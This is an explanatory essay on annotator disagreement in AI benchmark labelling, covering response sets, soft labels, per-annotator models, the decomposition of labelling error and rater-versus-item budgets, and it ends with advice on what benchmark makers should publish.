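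The human side of the experiment is weaker because Guerdan and colleagues had only forced-choice ratings from people. They calculated people's response sets by assuming various ways of resolving doubtful cases, within the range they had found for models. Forced choice can therefore do as much harm as the 30% figure, but nobody knows how often it does. If people who chose the negative answer would rarely have accepted the positive one, the KL divergence of the judge's votes from the human votes was nearly as good a guide as response sets. Collecting both forced-choice and response-set ratings for only 100 items also worked almost as well as having response sets for every item.

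In a multi-label task such as OPP-115, each answer in a response set should be a whole set of labels, because a student who marks First Party and Third Party means that both apply, not that either would be acceptable. For "We share your email address with advertisers", the defensible answers are {Third Party} and {First Party, Third Party}, depending on whether implied collection counts. If a system's output is scored against whichever set is closer, a system that follows either rule gets full marks, rather than the F1 of 0.67 it would get when scored against the other rule's set. A system that returns only {First Party} still loses points.

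A benchmark that accepts more answers also accepts more mistakes. Suppose five annotators each independently answer 5% of yes-or-no questions incorrectly, and every question has one clear answer. If the benchmark accepts any label that an annotator chose, it will accept both answers on about 23% of questions. Requiring two votes for an answer lowers this to about 2%, but it also removes defensible readings that only one person noticed. Reviewing the labels in a second round, as in *VariErr NLI*, is a better way to separate mistakes from defensible readings.

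### Predicting individuals and groups

A soft label doesn't record who disagrees with whom. Under *perspectivism*, the approach that Cabitza and colleagues advocate, researchers keep each annotator's labels separate and may train a model to predict them. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 120 works on disagreement and describes two main designs for such models. One uses the same representation of the text for all annotators but trains a separate predictor for each person. The other represents each annotator as a list of numbers, learned from that person's labels, and uses a single predictor that takes the text and this list as input. The second design can handle thousands of annotators who each labelled only a few items.

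Researchers can test such a model by holding back some of each person's labels. A model trained on two people's judgments of jokes about religion should be able to predict that one will call a new joke hateful and the other won't. *Jury Learning*, one of the systems in the survey, lets its user specify the make-up of a jury, then predicts how the members would vote and combines those predictions.

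People's inconsistency limits how well a model can predict their individual labels. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time. If a person's answers to a repeated yes-or-no question differ that often, and the inconsistency is spread evenly over items, a model that always predicted the person's usual answer would still get about 15% of labels wrong.

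Predicting a group's labels instead of each individual's requires fewer labels per person, but it works only where group membership affects how people label. In one study that Xu and Jurgens cite, members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. For word similarity, sentiment and language inference, demographic traits didn't consistently explain why annotators differed. Even for offensive language, moral values influenced labels more than geographic or cultural background did. A benchmark that reports "the view of women" or "the view of Indians" may therefore attribute to a group a view that varies more within groups than between them.

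The choice of annotators also affects the result, whichever method researchers use to keep their labels. Suppose 20% of one group and 80% of another find a joke hateful. If the groups are equally represented, the soft label is 50% hateful. If nine in ten annotators come from the first group, it is 26%. Researchers who know each annotator's group can reweight the votes to match a chosen population, but they still have to decide whether the benchmark should represent the views of a country's adults, a platform's users or the people the joke is about.

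*Dissecting Subjectivity and the "Ground Truth" Illusion in Data Annotation* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers and argues that annotation projects often impose Western norms as if they were universal. It also argues that workers with insecure incomes give the answers they think the client wants, to avoid losing pay. If so, raw labels understate disagreement, and publishing every vote can't recover opinions that annotators never gave. A project with this problem needs to change how it pays and recruits annotators before a better metric can help.

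### Separating the sources of disagreement

None of these scores shows whether annotators differ because an item is hard, because one of them is strict or because somebody was tired. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a method from psychology and survey research to estimate these effects separately. If annotator i labels item j on occasion t, they describe the error as

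error(i, j, t) = β(j) + ρ(i) + σ(i, j, t)

The first term, β, is the item's difficulty, the second, ρ, is a lasting tendency of the annotator, such as carelessness or lack of medical knowledge, and the last, σ, is situational noise, such as tiredness or distraction. For tasks with more than one defensible answer, Chew and colleagues add a term δ(i, j) for how annotator i's reading of item j differs from the shared one. Separating δ from σ requires people to label or judge the same items more than once.

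Because labels are categories, the model adds the terms on a log-odds scale and then converts the sum to the probability of an error.

Chew and colleagues tested the framework on *VariErr NLI*, the language-inference data whose four annotators later judged their own and one another's labels. They fitted three models. In the first, a label is an error if it departs from the consensus. In the second, it is an error if its annotator later rejected it. The third predicts whether a given judge will accept a given annotator's label. The table shows how much each source varied, as a standard deviation on the log-odds scale.

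| Source of variation | Departs from consensus | Rejected by its own annotator | Accepted by a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Annotator who gave the label | 0.30 | 1.19 | 0.13 |
| Occasion | 0.22 | – | – |
| Judge | – | – | 1.08 |
| Pairing of annotator and judge | – | – | 0.48 |

In the first model, a typical annotator disagrees with the consensus on a typical item about 18% of the time. This rises to 32% if the item is one standard deviation harder than average, and to 23% if instead the annotator is one standard deviation more error-prone. Item difficulty therefore matters more than differences between annotators when the consensus is the standard, but it hardly matters when the standard is annotators' own later judgement, where nearly all the measured variation is between people.

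The odds that a label departed from the consensus were nine times as high for ambiguous items, but this figure is less informative than it looks because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items partly from the pattern of labels. More interestingly, annotators were less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items (odds 0.68 times as high), so they evidently stood by readings that others didn't share.

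Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit individual truths better than a single shared one. The evidence is suggestive but thin. With only four annotators, one unusually self-critical person could account for most of the 1.19. The large differences between judges may reflect strictness rather than different readings of the text. The best evidence for different readings is the pairing effect, which shows that some people regularly accept each other's labels. But it accounts for only about a tenth of the variance in the third model, and part of it may come from people favouring their own work, since the sixteen pairs include each annotator judging their own labels. Chew and colleagues also warn that two annotators may agree because they share a shortcut, such as relying on words that both statements contain.

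Researchers could apply a simpler version of the model to OPP-115, because several students read each policy. It would show whether some students marked First Party more readily than others on comparable segments. It couldn't distinguish a student's consistent interpretation from a temporary lapse, since no student labelled the same policy twice.

### More items or more raters

All these methods work better with more labels per item, but a benchmark maker with money for 1,000 labels has to choose between labeling 1,000 items once and labeling 50 items twenty times. Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology have studied this choice by simulation. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found that even five to ten ratings per item on numerical scales are too few for many common metrics.

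*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended the simulation to categories. For each item, the simulator draws the share of people who would choose each label from a distribution fitted to a real dataset. It then draws a set of human labels and the same number of answers from each of two models. Model A answers with the same shares as people. In the main results, model B's shares are 70% human and 30% noise. Since A is better by design, a reliable benchmark should show a significant difference. The simulation covered totals of 100 to 50,000 annotations, with 1 to 500 raters per item, and repeated each combination 1,000 times.

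The next table gives the smallest budget at which the difference was significant. The number in brackets is the number of raters per item that produced the clearest result at that budget.

| Dataset | Accuracy against the majority vote | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| DICES, safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
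| D3code, offensiveness across 21 countries | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Jobs Q1, whose point of view a tweet gives | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Jobs Q3, job changes mentioned in a tweet | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

The metric matters so much because a majority vote hides small errors. Suppose 70% of people say yes to an item, as do 70% of model A's answers but only 60% of model B's. With very many answers from people and from each model, the majority is always "yes", so both models score 100% accuracy. With one answer from each, A matches a random person 58% of the time and B 54%, a gap that can be detected with enough items. Total variation compares the shares directly, so it benefits from more raters because they make the estimated shares more precise.

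*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary for Google Research, advises that the usual one to five raters are often too few, that reliable results often take more than ten, and that about 1,000 annotations can be enough. This is good advice for measuring the spread of opinion. For accuracy, however, one or two raters worked best on four of the five datasets, and Korn and Welty recommend adding items in that case.

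The smallest budgets shouldn't be taken literally. A thousand annotations with 120 raters per item cover only eight comments, and 250 annotations with 240 raters per item cover one tweet. This is enough in the simulation because model B's noise is equally strong on every item. A real model might handle insults well and fail on sarcasm, and eight comments would probably not reveal that. Pandita and colleagues also haven't checked the results on newly collected data, which they say would cost more than their laboratory can afford.

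The same group's earlier simulations treated every label as if it came from a new person, but annotators usually label many items, and a strict annotator affects all of them. A year later, in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled real labels while keeping track of who gave them. In the toxicity data, where the same people rated batches of 20 comments, this raised the number of annotations needed from 500 to 2,500 for accuracy and from 500 to 1,000 for Jensen-Shannon distance. The best number of raters for accuracy was still one on this dataset, but it was 40 for DICES and 100 for D3code. So even for accuracy, adding items isn't always better than adding raters.

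*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports rating more items. With a fixed budget, rating each document once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. This doesn't contradict the simulations, because a second rater adds little information about the spread of opinion, and the study had only three ratings per item. One rater and many items is a reasonable choice for a benchmark that only has to rank systems, but agreement can't be calculated from single ratings, so some items still need several raters.

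### Better guidelines or better models of disagreement

Many benchmark makers would rather prevent disagreement than model it. They can cite the Saudi compliance study, where one unclear phrase caused about half of the differences in strictness. Keeping such differences as a distribution would misrepresent a fault in the instructions as a diversity of views. Guerdan and colleagues, who propose response sets, also recommend clarifying the task first and using response sets only where instructions can't resolve the ambiguity.

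Plank, Basile and colleagues, and Munir and colleagues start from tasks where better instructions would only impose somebody's opinion. Xu and Jurgens cite an analysis of offensive language in which personal views and task design explained more disagreement than carelessness or missing information. Training annotators until they agree on which jokes are hateful would make the labels more consistent, but the labels would no longer show how readers react.

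The case for guidelines is strongest where the answer depends on a fact or an agreed rule, as in relabelling ImageNet, finding a retention period in a policy or checking legal compliance. A regulator has to decide yes or no whether a policy grants the right to a copy, and the correct answer doesn't depend on how many readers think it does. A trained lawyer with a written rule is a better source for the answer key than a hundred untrained readers. The benchmark can still record that trained readers disagreed, since a system that expresses doubt about such a clause may be more useful than one that is confident and right by luck.

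The case for modelling disagreement is strongest when the benchmark measures people's reactions, such as offence, perceived emotion or the helpfulness of an answer. The same policy text can need a single label or a model of disagreement, depending on the question. Whether a clause meets the law needs one answer, but Reidenberg and colleagues asked whether it misleads ordinary users, which depends on how many of them misread it.

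Soft labels let a platform choose its rule for contested comments after the labels are collected. A service for children might block anything that 20% of raters find toxic, while a forum for adults might require 60%. Both can use the same soft labels, whereas majority-vote labels fix the threshold at 50% for everyone.

For tasks in between, Chew and colleagues suggest checking where the labels vary. If they vary mostly between items, the benchmark maker should clarify the items and instructions, but if they vary mostly between annotators or pairs of annotators, the benchmark maker should keep the labels separate. A simpler test is to rewrite the guidelines, have the same people relabel a sample and ask why they changed their answers. Annotators who say "I hadn't seen that sentence" or "I didn't know what SCEA was" have corrected a label, while those who say "I still disagree, but the rule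 is clear now" have only complied with the new rule.

### What a benchmark should publish

The most important thing to publish is the raw labels, with an anonymous identifier that stays the same for each annotator across items. Pandita and colleagues note that most datasets lack such identifiers, and without them nobody can tell one strict annotator from several cautious ones. Anyone with the raw labels can build a majority key, a soft label or a set of accepted answers, so publishing them doesn't commit the benchmark maker to any one method. A multi-label benchmark should also record whether a blank means "no" or "not considered".

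The documentation should include the version of the guidelines that the annotators used, with examples, later rulings on difficult cases and a description of how much context appeared on the screen. For OPP-115, this would include how the tool displayed section headings. If the rules changed partway through, each label needs a date or version number. The documentation should also state how the project recruited, trained and paid its annotators.

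Benchmarks should report agreement separately for each category, along with the name of the coefficient, the number of items and the share of positive labels. In OPP-115, a single average would hide the gap in agreement between the Do Not Track and Other categories, and without the counts readers wouldn't know how few segments the Do Not Track figure is based on.

Evaluations should report system scores separately for disputed and undisputed items, as Brackin does, along with the number of items in each group and the number of raters per item. The number of raters matters because it affects which items count as disputed. If 90% of people would give an item the same yes-or-no label, three raters will disagree about it 27% of the time and ten raters 65% of the time. On the same texts, a benchmark with ten raters per item will therefore have more disputed items than one with three, and those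 items will be easier on average.
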